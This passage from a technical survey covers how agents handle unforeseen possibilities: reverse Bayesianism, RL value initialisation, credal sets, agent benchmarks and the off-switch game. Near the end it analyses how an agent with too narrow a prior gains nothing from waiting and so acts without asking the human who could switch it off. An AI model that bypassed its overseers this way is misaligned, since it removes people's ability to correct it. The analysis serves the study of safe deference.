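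The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø use the catch-all for outcomes instead of hypotheses. In an example from *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), each of two medicines may succeed, fail or have an effect that nobody has conceived of. This gives nine combinations, of which the agent can fully describe only four. Bets used to measure the agent's beliefs must be ones that someone could settle, so a bet can offer the unknown effect as a prize only on the condition that someone discovers it. If both medicines simply worked, nobody would know what to deliver. Karni and Vierø use bets restricted in this way to derive a probability and a utility for the unknown outcome from the agent's preferences. Their result shows that a consistent agent can act as if it had both numbers, but an agent that is still forming its preferences cannot use the result to find them.

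### Reverse Bayesianism

The agent may eventually find out what it was missing. Bayes' rule cannot represent this, because it only removes possibilities and never raises a probability from 0. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, proposed a rule for the opposite process. New possibilities take probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios among the old ones stay fixed. If P₀ and P₁ are the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, and A and B are old possibilities with positive probability, then

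P₁(A) / P₁(B) = P₀(A) / P₀(B).

When an agent learns of a new possibility, reverse Bayesianism keeps the old probabilities in proportion but doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility gets, which can change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent in the mixture case gives a safe ratio a probability of 0.9 and an unsafe one 0.1. With payoffs of 1 for a safe batch and −5 for an unsafe one, running the process has an expected utility of 0.4. The agent then learns that a residue might react and make the batch unsafe, and gives this a probability of 0.1. The old probabilities shrink to 0.81 and 0.09, still 9 to 1, and the expected utility falls to 0.81 − 5 × 0.19 = −0.14, so the agent refuses. If it had given the residue a probability of 0.05, the expected utility would be 0.13 and it would run the process.

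Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on preferences, roughly that discovering a new possibility should not change how an agent ranks bets that differ only on the old ones. They apply the rule to new outcomes, such as Columbus's discovery of a continent he could not have listed in advance, and to new connections between familiar things. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about yellow fever but had not imagined that mosquitoes breeding in the bowls could spread it. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) extends the rule to sampling. An agent that considers red marbles twice as likely as blue ones keeps those odds after drawing a marble of a colour it had never imagined.

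One kind of counterexample arises because discoveries usually bring ordinary evidence too. Suppose the agent learns about residues by seeing one through an inspection window, and a residue is three times as likely to be visible when the ratio is unsafe. The odds of a safe ratio should then fall from 9:1 to 3:1. In *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), the agent first adds the new possibility without changing the odds among the old ones, then updates on what it saw. This reconciles the rule with such cases but makes it hard to test, since an observer who knows only the agent's beliefs before and after the discovery cannot separate the effects of the two steps.

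A more troubling counterexample depends on which possibilities count as old. Suppose the agent knows that the tank holds one of two recipes, A, which is safe, and B, which is not, and gives each a probability of 1/2. It then realizes that there is a third recipe, C, which is also unsafe. If the agent keeps the ratio of A to B and treats all three recipes alike, each gets 1/3, and the probability of safety falls to 1/3. If it instead keeps the ratio of "safe" to "unsafe", the probability of safety stays at 1/2, and B and C share the other 1/2. The agent cannot keep both ratios unless it gives C a probability of 0. Before it can apply reverse Bayesianism, it therefore has to decide whether C adds to the possibilities or divides one of them, much as it needs an agreed list of possibilities before it can apply the principle of indifference.

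An agent with a catch-all can sometimes avoid this choice. If it had set aside 0.1 for "something else", it could take the residue's probability from that reserve and leave the other probabilities alone. But the reserve need not shrink with each discovery. Karni and Vierø point out that exploring the Earth left less to discover, whereas discovering atoms raised questions nobody had thought to ask.

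### New states in reinforcement learning

An agent in a new situation must choose an action as well as revise its probabilities. A reinforcement learning agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. For each state it knows, it estimates the state's value, which is the total reward it can expect from there, and the value of each action it could take. If it reaches a state it doesn't know, it has no estimates to act on.

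*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called noninformative value expansion for setting initial values when an agent reaches a state its model left out. The new state starts with the average value of the states the agent already knows. Each action starts with its average value across those states, and the agent first takes the action with the highest average. Ordinary learning then corrects the estimates.

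For example, if the known states have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a new state starts at their average, 0.5. The average depends on how the agent divides up its states. If it had recorded the state with value 0.8 as two states, the new state would start at 0.575.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's total regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. They measure regret against the best policy for an agent that knows every state from the start. Since the bound grows as √T, the average regret per episode approaches 0. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent can discover unknown states at an affordable cost, because the best algorithms for fully known state spaces have bounds that grow at the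 same rate.

The adaptation may still increase the bound considerably. The last term is not in the original algorithm's bound, and it is larger than the first term whenever HS is greater than A. With 10 steps (H), 100 states (S) and 4 actions (A), it is about 16 times as large.

The proof also needs strong assumptions. There are finitely many states and actions, and every episode starts from the same familiar state. Every action must have some chance of leading from any state to any other. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability over 10,000 episodes of 10 steps, that chance must be at least 0.4%. The agent will then probably meet any given state within the first 100 episodes, so it cannot avoid the unknown. The "homeland condition" also requires that, with high probability, unknown states are no better than the average known one. Like Kosoy's bounds, the result does not cover an agent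 that could destroy its plant.

### Optimistic and pessimistic starting values

Under the homeland condition, an average is optimistic, meaning that it is at least as high as the true value. Zhu and colleagues want the agent's estimates to have this property, and they show that multiplying the average by any number below 1 can break it. Many learning algorithms are designed to overestimate, because high estimates make an agent explore.

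Suppose a familiar process yields 0.5 a day, and the agent discovers another that yields either 0.2 or 0.8. If the agent's initial estimate for the new process is 1, it tries the process. If the yield turns out to be 0.2, the agent lowers its estimate and goes back, having lost 0.3 for each day of the trial. If its initial estimate is 0, it stays with the familiar process and never gets evidence against that estimate. It then forgoes 0.3 a day forever if the new process yields 0.8. Leike and Hutter's agent, which believed that disobedience led to hell, was stuck for a similar reason.

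Optimism corrects itself only if the agent survives the trial. Suppose there is a probability q that trying the new process destroys the plant, at a cost of 1,000, and otherwise the agent gains 0.3 a day for N days. The trial is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × 0.3N > 1,000q.

With 1,000 days left, q can be as high as 0.23, but with 10 days left it must be below 0.003. An agent that has just discovered the process has no data on q, so its starting value for q effectively determines its choice, unless it can ask a mentor. Optimism is most dangerous when harm is irreversible or when many copies of the same agent make the same trial at once, and pessimism is most dangerous when the familiar option is poor or getting worse.

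*Unintended Consequences* (2026) builds this attitude into the value of an action. An agent that suspects its model is incomplete values action a at

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected value under the model),

where v* is the value it assigns to unknown outcomes and ξ(a) is the weight it gives them. In the mixture case, let the probability of safety be 0.9, and let ξ be 0.05 for running the process and 0 for refusing. Running it is then worth 0.38 + 0.05v*, so the agent goes ahead if v* is above −7.6. But if refusing has the same ξ, the v* terms cancel and the agent decides as if its model were complete. A fear of the unknown produces caution only if the agent thinks that one option exposes it to the unknown more than another.

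### What evolution does without a model

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard formalism of reinforcement learning excludes the qualitatively unknown. Researchers usually train an agent in a fixed environment and assume that it will later work in the same one. Variants of the formalism allow for noise or changing conditions, but a person has to specify in advance what may change. A developer can add random errors to a robot's sensors, for example, but cannot add a kind of machine nobody has invented yet.

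The usual objective also limits how far ahead an agent looks. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a loss of 10,000 that occurs 1,000 steps later counts as a loss of only about 0.4. Training in separate episodes has a similar effect. A robot may learn to finish each task slightly faster in a way that wears out its motors, because the damage doesn't carry over to the next episode. Lehman and colleagues conclude that optimizing hard for the anticipated situations can make an agent more fragile in others.

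Evolution has no model of the future, yet the organisms it produces often cope with new surroundings. Zebra mussels, for example, spread rapidly after reaching the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. Lehman and colleagues attribute this robustness to four features of evolution. It produces many different ways of living, which serve as bets on the future. It tests them indefinitely and keeps those that persist. Each species' adaptations create new situations for the others. And evolution can revise any part of an organism, including how it learns. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, likewise recommend combining optimization for problems that can be specified with an open-ended search for novelty for the rest.

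The biological evidence is weaker than it looks, because people notice the species that spread and not the ones that die on arrival. Diversity also protects life as a whole much better than it protects any one lineage. Trilobites, for example, died out after more than 200 million years. An agent in charge of a single plant cannot risk losing most of its bets. Its designers could train many different policies and discard those that fail in simulated emergencies, as Lehman and colleagues suggest, but someone would have to imagine the emergencies. Their example of an aircraft that carries spare fuel applies more directly to a single agent. The spare fuel adds a little to the cost of every flight and helps in many emergencies, including some that nobody predicted.

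### Can broad training replace a model of the unknown?

A formalism determines what training rewards, but it does not limit what the trained system can do. A system that learns from enough different problems may acquire general methods that also work on new ones. Lehman and colleagues accept much of this. They call it an incredible scientific discovery that large models trained on very broad data can handle so much of the open world. They also grant that human reasoning in the training data may help models handle surprises, but doubt it is enough.

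Evolution, like training, works only from past cases. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) contrasts a nervous system that recognizes the exact outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognizes what snakes have in common. Only the second helps an animal that meets a new kind of snake. If evolution produced general solutions from past cases, training's reliance on past cases is no reason to think it can't do the same.

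The ARC puzzles provide some evidence for this reply. François Chollet designed them to require skills that a model's training data barely covers, and language models did poorly on them until OpenAI's o3 scored far higher in late 2024. Against the reply, Lehman and colleagues cite invented references, long plans that fail because of small errors, and self-driving cars confused by traffic lights on the back of a trailer. These failures date from 2024 or earlier and are weak evidence about current systems, because models have improved so much since then. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, are a more lasting problem, because attackers look for inputs that the developers did not foresee.

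A system that succeeds on an unfamiliar task may adapt well, or its training may have been broad enough to include something similar. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) proposes a way to tell which. Agents would train on a game such as chess, then face variants of it, and finally play an entirely different game such as poker or backgammon. They would see only five to ten demonstrations and have no model of the new rules. The rules could also change without warning during play, so that a rook moved like a bishop. A model that has read about most existing games would have to be tested on newly invented changes.

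### Fixed strategies when the rules change

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) measures how strategies that cannot adapt perform when a game's payoffs or rules change. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Thirty strategies played one another for 100 rounds per pair, first with the normal payoffs and then under 20 altered sets of payoffs. In two-player poker, ten strategies played 1,000 hands per pair under the normal rules and under each of five changes, such as swapping the players' hands or reordering the ranks of the cards.

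In the prisoner's dilemma, the average scores of 27 of the 30 strategies differed from their normal level with 99% confidence, and one more did with 95% confidence. Multiplying all the payoffs by 100 had no effect, but reversing their order caused large shifts. The average scores of strategies that always cooperated or always defected ranged from about 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the payoffs. The average score of Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, stayed within a narrow range.

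The poker changes were mostly less disruptive. Swapping hands shifted the players' shares of the money by about 0.09 on average, and allowing players only to go all-in or fold after the first shared cards shifted them by about 0.07. The other three changes had smaller effects. The player that acted at random had the highest average score under the altered rules. Kejriwal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that its play had no pattern for a new rule to disrupt.

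These scores measure performance relative to the opponents. The two scores in each match add up to 1, so the average over all strategies is always 0.5, and the 27 shifts cannot all be losses. The measure may also make Tit-for-Tat look better than it is. Tit-for-Tat copies its opponent, so each player exploits the other almost equally often, and its relative score stays near one half under almost any payoffs, even if both players do badly.

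The experiment shows that a fixed strategy's success under one set of rules poorly predicts its success under another. It does not test the claim that broad training produces general adaptation, because none of the strategies could learn the new rules. Kejriwal and colleagues leave tests of language models and agents built on them for future work.

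## Agents tested against one another

Since 2024, several groups have tested Bayesian, credal and infra-Bayesian agents on the same simulated problems to see which earn the most reward and which avoid disaster. Unlike Tit-for-Tat and its rivals, which could not learn from the new rules they faced, these agents can learn.

### Betting on a coin of unknown bias

In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024), Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis compared agents in a betting game, building on tests that Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng published in 1999. An agent watches four tosses of a coin and may then bet on the fifth. A computer draws a price δ at random between 0 and 1. A bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and abstaining pays 0. Each test has 1,000 games with the same coin, and the agent remembers every earlier toss. The coin's chance of heads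 is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, but the agents know only that it never changes.

One player was a Bayesian with a flat prior over all possible chances, so it followed Laplace's rule of succession. Its rivals had credal sets, which they combined with nine different decision rules. The Bayesian earned the highest average profit across the five coins. Radzvilas and colleagues report that it beat every rival when the coin was strongly biased. With the other coins, some rivals matched it but none did better.

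The Bayesian was also the best at avoiding a net loss, although people often recommend credal sets for their caution. An agent that abstains loses nothing in that game, but it also wins nothing to cover its losses once it starts to bet.

Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) show how the rules differ in a follow-up study, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory*, which ran 1,000 tests for each coin. Their credal set ranges from a prior equivalent to having seen 1 head and 99 tails to one equivalent to having seen 99 heads and 1 tail. Suppose 24 of the first 25 tosses land heads. The Bayesian's probability of heads is then 0.926, while the credal set still ranges from 0.2 to 0.984. At a price of 0.55, the players act as follows.

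| Player | Decision |
|---|---|
| Bayesian with a flat prior | Bet on heads |
| Hurwicz, with weight 3/4 on the best case | Bet on heads |
| Hurwicz, with weight 1/4 on the best case | Abstain |
| Maximin | Abstain |
| Minimax regret | Abstain |
| Maximum entropy within the range | Bet on tails |
| Interval dominance | Choose at random among all three |

The maximum-entropy player uses the probability in its range that is closest to 1/2, so it bets on tails after seeing 24 heads in 25 tosses. Of the players with credal sets, the more optimistic Hurwicz player earned the most and the maximin player the least. The minimax-regret player and the more pessimistic Hurwicz player avoided net losses nearly as well as the Bayesian. The interval-dominance player was by far the worst at avoiding them because it often bets on the wrong side by chance.

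The differences in profit are small over a whole test. If the chance of heads is p and an agent's probability is q, the agent backs the wrong side only when the price lies between p and q. Averaged over all prices, this costs (p − q)² per game. An agent that knew a coin had a 0.9 chance of heads would earn 0.41 per game on average, or 410 per test. By this calculation, the flat-prior Bayesian falls short of that total by less than 0.2. The maximin player abstains when the price lies within its range, which happened in about 77 games per test. Abstaining costs it about 8, or 2% of the total, and half of that is lost in the first 20 games. Radzvilas and colleagues reply that a small advantage can be decisive between competitors, such as two teams racing to make the same discovery.

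Most of the gap comes from the choice of credal set. The set is close to Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 100, whereas the usual value of s is 1 or 2. The more optimistic Hurwicz player bets on heads whenever the price is below the midpoint of its range. After h heads in n tosses, that midpoint is (h + 50)/(n + 100), so a Bayesian whose prior was equivalent to 50 heads and 50 tails would make the same bets. With s = 2, the midpoint equals the flat-prior Bayesian's probability, so the Hurwicz player and that Bayesian would make the same bets.

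Radzvilas and colleagues see a dilemma, because an agent with a narrower set of priors would earn more but the set would represent its initial ignorance less well. But Walley's model with s = 2 starts with a wider range than theirs (0 to 1, compared with 0.01 to 0.99) and would still match the Bayesian under the Hurwicz rule. An agent's earnings depend more on how quickly its priors respond to evidence than on how far apart they are.

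The same is true of single priors, and Radzvilas and colleagues acknowledge that the players with credal sets would beat many Bayesians whose priors were strongly biased. They also suggest that the flat-prior Bayesian would do badly at guessing the share of heads in all 5,000 tosses of a test, because it would be confident that the share is close to one half. This is a mistake, because a flat prior over the coin's chance of heads makes every total from 0 to 5,000 heads equally likely.

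### Other ways of updating

The follow-up study mainly tested whether players learn faster using Dempster's rule of combination than by updating each member of a credal set by Bayes' rule. The Dempster-Shafer players started with a mass of 0.01 on heads, 0.01 on tails and 0.98 on the set of both, which gives the same initial range as the credal set. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, their range was 0.206 to 0.976, slightly narrower than the credal set's range of 0.2 to 0.984. Their profits and net losses were almost identical to those of the credal players with the same decision rules.

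This result is limited evidence about Dempster's rule in general. To turn the tosses into a mass function, Radzvilas and colleagues used the formula (h + 1)/(n + 100) for the mass on heads, which gives only 0.2 for 24 heads in 25 tosses. The evidence was already weak before Dempster's rule combined it with anything. With Walley's formula and s = 2, the same tosses would have put a mass of 24/27, or 0.889, on heads. Radzvilas and colleagues stress that they tested only one way of applying the theory.

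Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, tested alpha cut, a rule its supporters propose as a cure for belief inertia. The rule removes any member of the credal set that gave the evidence less than α times the highest probability any member gave it. With α set to 0.75 and the more optimistic Hurwicz rule, Peden and colleagues found no significant difference in profit between alpha cut and ordinary updating.

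In their simulation, the lowest probability of heads is always at least three-quarters of the highest, and the same holds for tails. After eight heads in nine tosses, the range is 0.736 to 0.982 for heads and 0.688 to 0.917 for tails. At a price of 0.7 the agent bets on tails, as it would without the cut, while the Bayesian correctly bets on heads. The lower limits for heads and tails add up to more than 1, so someone can exploit the agent. For example, after three heads in four tosses, it pays 0.6 for a ticket on heads and 0.6 for a ticket on tails. Only one ticket pays 1, so the agent is certain to lose 0.2.

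Peden and colleagues found another problem when the agent starts with the vacuous credal set. After a single head, its range for the probability of heads becomes 0.75 to 1, and the next 199 heads do not change that range.

Both problems arise because the simulation applies the cut separately to each outcome of the next toss. An agent could instead apply it once to the whole record. A distribution with a fixed chance p of heads gives 200 heads in a row a probability of p²⁰⁰, which is at least 0.75 only if p is at least 0.9986. The lower limit on p would therefore keep rising with each head. The agent would also have a single set of distributions, so its lowest probabilities for heads and tails could never add up to more than 1. The experiment is a fair criticism of one version of alpha cut, but the basic idea may still work.

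One other player matched the flat-prior Bayesian by using calibration, a method based on the work of Kyburg and Jon Williamson. The agent's range is a confidence interval for the coin's chance of heads, and it starts at 0 to 1. With a significance level of 0.5, far higher than scientists normally use, the range becomes 0.25 to 1 after one head and about 0.995 to 1 after 292 heads in a row. With the more optimistic Hurwicz rule, the agent then makes nearly the same bets as it would with a flat prior. But calibration does not follow Bayes' rule, so bets made over time can guarantee the agent a loss unless it takes its earlier choices into account.

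### When the better option may be a trap

An agent can never lose more than 1 in a coin game. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, by Manish Aryal and colleagues, tests agents in a game where one mistake can lose far more. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. Nothing else can happen in a safe world, but in a risky world the arm with the higher chance of reward occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000.

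The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm gave more reward, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents had a prior over both. The table shows the results for Bayesians that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
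|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian draws a hypothesis at random, with probabilities set by its beliefs, and acts as if it were true. This barely helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

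When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret each round, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent did so 99 times. The Bayesian agent's median regret was lower here because the median leaves out rare disasters. But even if the Bayesian agent lost about 600 in each risky world, its average regret would rise by only about 6, since such worlds made up 1% of the total.

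The experiment does not show that a Bayesian needs an accurate prior to be safe. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm costs about 9.6 on average, compared with a gain of 0.4 from choosing the same arm in a safe world. Once a Bayesian knows which arm pays better, it is indifferent between the arms if its probability q of a risky world satisfies

0.4 × (1 − q) = 9.6 × q, which gives q = 0.4/10 = 4%.

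A Bayesian that gives a risky world a prior probability above about 4% would therefore avoid the arm with the higher reward, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1% and 99%. The principle of indifference, which gives a risky world a probability of 1/2, would have made the Bayesian cautious too, but also as overcautious as the infra-Bayesian agent in the mostly safe worlds. The catastrophes came from a prior that gave danger too low a probability, and any other way of representing beliefs could include the same mistake. An advantage of the infra-Bayesian agent is that its designer does not need to choose this probability, but in this problem the agent always acts as if danger were nearly certain.

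Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues has a similar limitation. In each round, the first arm's chance of giving a reward can take any value from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second arm's any value from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of them chose the first arm. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second.

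The coin and the trap favour different agents because they reward different kinds of learning. In the coin game, the agent sees every toss whether or not it bets, and past tosses reliably predict future ones, so an agent that responds quickly to a few tosses earns more. In a risky world, an agent that quickly learns which arm pays better also goes to the trap sooner. It learns almost nothing about the danger from the payments, because a trapped arm looks like a safe one until the catastrophe occurs. The figures are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, so a pull without one lowers the odds of a risky world by only about 1% on average. A Bayesian that starts with a prior of 1% has no reason to stop until the catastrophe happens.

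The results also depend on which agents were compared. The coin studies compared a responsive single prior with credal sets whose members responded slowly. The trap experiment compared a very cautious agent with a Bayesian agent that was either right or badly wrong about the danger. Neither comparison shows that single priors or credal sets are better in general.

### Agents that meet other agents

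Agents that act in a group also have to predict one another. Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, simulated the evolution of a population whose agents used different decision rules. They placed 200 agents on a grid of 400 decision problems with random payoffs between 0 and 100. Each problem came with a set of probability distributions. Agents that used maximin or minimized regret worked with the whole set, while each agent that maximized expected utility drew one distribution from it at random. After 50 rounds, new agents replaced the 10% that had earned the least, and were more likely to inherit rules that had earned more. Galeazzi and Rich ran each version 100 times, for up to 500 generations.

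When agents faced problems alone, a form of minimax regret usually took over the population if there were three available actions, and expected utility usually did if there were five or seven. When pairs of agents played games with random payoffs, maximin and minimax regret did somewhat better than they had alone, but expected utility still did best with seven actions.

The result was very different in coordination games, in which the best reply to any action is the same action. Either maximin or minimax regret always took over, and quickly. One reason is that expected-utility agents with different probabilities often choose different actions and so fail to coordinate. Galeazzi and Rich tested whether this was the only reason by giving all the expected-utility agents the same distribution in each game. These agents then coordinated with one another but still rarely survived, partly because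 they often coordinated on a poor outcome.

For example, suppose two players earn 11 if both choose action I, 12 if both choose II and 13 if both choose III, and much less if their choices differ. Agents that think the other player will probably choose I also choose I, and they earn 11. In Galeazzi and Rich's version of this game, maximin agents with no information choose II and regret minimizers choose III, so both types earn more when they play against their own type.

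These results support using sets of probabilities for a reason unrelated to caution. Rules that use the whole set depend more on the payoffs, which all players can see, and less on an arbitrary guess about the other player. But Galeazzi and Rich assigned the agents their beliefs, and no agent could learn from others' past behaviour. They also drew the single distributions at random. A Bayesian agent that chose a central member of the set, or learned which action was common, might have coordinated better.

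### Neural networks that output credal sets

The agents in these simulations have a few hand-written hypotheses. By contrast, a neural network that classifies images learns from examples and normally outputs a single probability for each class. Researchers have developed several ways to make it output a credal set instead.

One common way to represent ignorance is to train several networks on the same data and use the range of their predictions. This takes a lot of computation, and the networks may all make the same mistake. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) uses one network with two output layers. Suppose 70% of the people who labelled a picture called it a cat. Wang and Chau replace this label with the set of all distributions that give "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. They train one layer to minimize its loss under the least favourable distribution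 in the set, and the other to minimize its loss under the most favourable one. The network's credal set consists of the two layers' predictions and all mixtures of them, and Wang and Chau use the distance between the two predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

This distance represents what the labels did not determine. It is useful when people disagree about familiar pictures, but the two layers will not necessarily differ on an unfamiliar one. Wang and Chau describe this kind of uncertainty as complementing the kind that comes from limited data.

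Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, trains networks to output Dempster-Shafer belief functions. The network can put mass on a set such as "cat or dog" when it cannot distinguish the two. Ten classes give 1,013 sets of two or more classes, so the network uses only some of them. It applies the pignistic transformation to get a single prediction and uses the width of the corresponding credal set as a sign of ignorance. Manchingal also adapts the method to language models, which then predict a belief function for each next word or part of a word.

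In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) base the credal set on how closely a new input resembles the training examples. Each example gets a weight between 0 and 1 according to how similar its representation in the network is to the new input's. The sum of the weights, e, measures how much relevant evidence there is. The method then keeps every possible distribution that fits the weighted examples at least α times as well as the best one does. Alpha cut uses the same idea, but this method applies it to all the local evidence at once.

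Suppose all the similar examples belong to class A. The lowest probability of A in the credal set is then α^(1/e). If α is 0.95, this is 0.995 when e is 10, but 0.006 when e is 0.01. The network's best guess may be the same in both cases, but the set is narrow for the familiar input and nearly vacuous for the unfamiliar one.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often test such methods by training a network on one collection of images and then showing it images from others. Löhr and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and tested whether its credal sets could distinguish new images of the same kind from those in four other collections. The score is the probability that a random image from another collection gets a higher uncertainty value than a random new image of the CIFAR-10 kind, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored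 between 0.929 and 0.980 across the four collections, compared with 0.912 to 0.972 for the best earlier methods.

They also tested a network on increasingly distorted images of blood cells. As the distortion grew and the network became less accurate, its credal sets became much wider. The sets produced by the earlier methods hardly widened, even though those methods also became less accurate.

The test with unfamiliar collections is controversial. Löhr and colleagues cite an objection by Li and colleagues (2025), who argue that Bayesian and ensemble methods represent uncertainty about the label, not about whether the input comes from a different source. For example, the label of a blurred picture may be uncertain even though the animal is familiar, while a network trained only on cats and dogs may confidently classify a fox as a dog. A method's score on this test therefore does not show how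 well it represents uncertainty about labels.

Löhr and colleagues point out that their method compares each input directly with the training data, though they do not claim to settle the question. This comparison makes the test more appropriate for their method than for ensembles. The high score is also less surprising, because the method widens the set whenever an input is far from the training examples. They acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the network's representations, and it can still fail if the network represents an unfamiliar input in nearly the same way as a familiar one.

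### Credal sets and risk aversion

A wider credal set helps an agent only if it leads to better decisions. Löhr and colleagues combine their sets with conditional value at risk, the average of the worst losses, such as the worst 5%. Their agent chooses the prediction that limits these losses under the least favourable distribution in the set. This protects it against unknown chances and also against a known chance of a large loss, which maximin expected utility alone may accept.

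Löhr and colleagues compared the method with its rivals on distorted images of tissue. The method's average loss on the worst cases was no higher than that of the rival methods, whether they averaged the worst 1%, 5% or 20%. Its average loss across all cases was slightly higher than its rivals' when there was little distortion and lower when there was a lot.

Another test of the approach uses a simulated driving task. A short route to the destination crosses three hazardous squares, and a longer route avoids them. The short route has a higher expected reward but ends in a crash in about 27% of drives. The agents cannot explore and have to plan from a fixed record with many observations of ordinary squares but only a few of each hazardous one.

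An agent that maximized expected reward using the observed crash rates always took the short route. A risk-averse agent that used the same rates avoided the short route once the record contained enough crashes, but took it when there were none, because it then treated a crash as impossible. The risk-averse agent with credal sets always took the long route and never crashed.

The comparison between the two risk-averse agents is the most informative, because they differ only in how they represent ignorance. A crash rate of 27% corresponds to a 10% chance of crashing on each hazardous square. If the record contained five observations of each square, the probability that it included no crashes would be about 0.21. The agent without credal sets would then consider the road perfectly safe.

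A Bayesian with a flat prior would not make this mistake. After five safe crossings of a square, it would assign a probability of 1/7 to a crash on the next crossing. If it treated the three squares as independent, it would put the probability of a crash somewhere on the short route at about 0.37, which is higher than the true figure. A risk-averse Bayesian would therefore probably take the long route too. The experiment gives a strong reason not to treat unobserved events as impossible, but it does not compare credal sets with a sensible prior.

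## Agents that ask, defer or stay put

The agents in those tests had to decide alone. In the mixture case, an operator may already have measured the ratio, and the agent could let the operator decide. Whether the agent has a reason to defer depends on how it represents its ignorance.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot is designed to maximize the person's utility but does not know exactly what the person wants. It can take a proposed action at once, which yields an unknown utility U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also wait for the person, who knows U, to let it act or switch it off.

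A rational person blocks the action when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without the person, the robot can get only the larger of E[U] and 0. Waiting is never worse:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, whatever U is. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, since the person's decision is free evidence about U.

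In the mixture case, an operator who knows the ratio lets only safe batches through, so asking the operator has an expected payoff of p, the agent's probability of safety. This exceeds the best the agent could expect alone by the smaller of p and 5(1 − p), which is 0.625 for an agent with an even distribution over x and about 0.31 for one with an even distribution over 1/x. Alone, the first agent refuses and the second runs the process, but both do better by asking, so the parameterization no longer changes the decision. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the parameterization matters again, because the first agent still asks but the second runs the process without asking.

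A maximin agent whose probability of safety ranges from 5/8 to 15/16 also asks, because waiting has a lower expectation of 5/8 and refusing has one of 0. With the vacuous credal set, which represents complete ignorance, waiting and refusing both have a lower expectation of 0, since every batch might be unsafe. The agent then has no reason to seek help, and any penalty for asking makes it refuse.

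The gain from waiting also depends on how widely the agent spreads its beliefs about U. If these follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is worth

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below a given point.

| Mean of U | Standard deviation | Probability that U is negative | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
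|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 42% | 0.4 | 1.014 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.402 |

An agent that is certain that the utility U of its action is 0.4 assigns a value of 0.4 both to acting now and to asking a person first, even if U is really −5 and the person would have stopped it. Because it expects to gain nothing by asking, it will act without asking if asking has even a slight drawback. A prior that is too narrow can therefore lead an agent to bypass the person who could correct it.

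Making the agent as uncertain as possible is not a good solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When the person errs or sees less

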